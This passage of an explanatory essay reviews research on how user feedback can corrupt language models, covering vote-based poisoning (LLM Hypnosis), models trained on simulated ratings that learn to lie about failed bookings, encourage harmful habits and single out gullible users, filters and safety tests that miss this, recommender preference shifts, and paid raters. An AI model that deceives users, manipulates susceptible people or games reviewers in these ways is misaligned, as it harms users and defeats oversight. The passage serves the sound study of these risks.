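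In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user with no special access could teach a language model false information using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. They mixed misleading votes with ordinary feedback, trained a small open model on the mixture, and then tested it with ordinary questions.

In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%, and false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests wouldn't notice the damage.

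The effect on facts was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With moderate amounts of misleading feedback, it answered as it had before training. Even when half of a large training set was misleading, false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers. In open-ended coding tasks, however, the model produced an insecure pattern 60% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

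Hillel and colleagues found that the number of misleading votes mattered more than their share of the data. They suggest that this is because misleading votes all push the model towards the same answer, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to counteract them. If so, a company can't rely on a large volume of honest feedback to outweigh a campaign of misleading votes. It would need to look for users whose votes repeatedly favour the same unusual claim. The researchers did not test any defences, and commercial chatbots may have safeguards that their open model lacked.

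Typed complaints carry a similar risk, as Kleine Buening and colleagues warned about their own training method.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

A model can also earn good ratings by misleading honest users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users. They started with a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and placed it in four kinds of conversation.

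| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Persuading the user, who then enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
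| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Another language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations with the trained model, and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

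The booking test shows most clearly how a model can suppress complaints. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error, but they couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, so the model could avoid a bad rating by lying. Cursor's coding model similarly avoided rejection by not writing code, but its users could see that the code was missing.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning those users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

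A made-up example shows why training favours treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 98% of users give frank answers an average rating of 0.8 and encouraging ones 0.2, while the other 2%, who are susceptible, give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the model is frank with everyone, its average rating is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. If it encourages only the susceptible users, the average rises to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802. The gain is small, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gets it without lowering its ratings from other users.

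In the main experiment, the model had a description of each user that hinted at whether they were gullible. When the descriptions instead differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned which colour went with gullible users. When the descriptions were identical, it had to identify gullible users from the conversation and made more mistakes. In that test, it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with others.

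### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training to each round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits. But it did better on standard safety tests, so the extra training made the model look safer without removing the problem.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to notice. In the conversations about habits and politics,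 filtering removed much of the worst behaviour, but the trained model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed much of the change, since a model can pass them if it misbehaves only with the kinds of people the tests don't include. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training.

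The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful advice had good experiences afterwards, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. We therefore can't infer from the study how often real feedback would produce such a model. The result for 2% of users makes this objection less serious, since only a small minority needs to respond this way.

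The simulated ratings are more plausible given later evidence from real users in the GPT-4o episode and in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. But neither case established that a deployed model had learned to single out susceptible users.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can also reduce complaints by changing its users' tastes. Suppose a user doesn't want 600 of the 1,000 posts in her feed and hides 2% of those, or 12. After months of similar posts, she has got used to many of them and objects to only 300, so at the same rate she hides 6, half as many as before, although the feed hasn't changed.

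Whether the feed now gives her more value depends on whether we use her original judgment or her current one. It does by her current judgment, but a company that accepts that standard has a reason to make users easier to please. Not every change of taste is manipulation, though, since people also learn to enjoy jazz or become interested in politics.

Carroll's earlier paper on this problem, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposes that developers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. They define some changes as "safe shifts" and penalise the recommender for moving users away from them. The standard could be what users wanted at the start, or what they would have come to want if the recommendations had been random. The second option allows for some natural change.

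In tests, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed much closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The tests measured preferences rather than complaints, so they don't show how much a change in taste would reduce hiding. The method also depends on a model of how preferences lead to choices. Developers can check its predictions of behaviour, but they can't observe the preferences themselves.

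### Why paid raters are harder to flood

Preference labels from paid raters are less exposed to outside campaigns because the company decides who rates what. Suppose it has 1,000 raters, 50 of whom are secretly working together, and sends each pair of answers to three raters at random. If the majority vote decides each result, the group will control about 0.7% of the results. As users of a public chatbot, all 50 could vote on the same answer.

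A company can also check its raters' work. When Ju and colleagues hired workers to judge the BlenderBot messages, they included a test conversation with a known answer and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. These measures deal well with carelessness. If each rater independently errs 20% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong only about 10% of the time.

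A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If 70% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a majority of three will choose the flattering one 78% of the time. Williams and colleagues also cite research by Wen and others in which models trained on human judgments learned to convince people that wrong answers were right. Paid raters can therefore teach a model to flatter or mislead even when no outsider interferes.

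A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that learns from its own users may have information about their worries, habits and past conversations. Raters are less protected when they hold the conversations themselves, because they may reveal the same kinds of information.

Companies can also give raters information that users don't have. In the booking test, a rater who could see the failed tool call would know that the model had lied, while the user would find out only when she arrived without a ticket.
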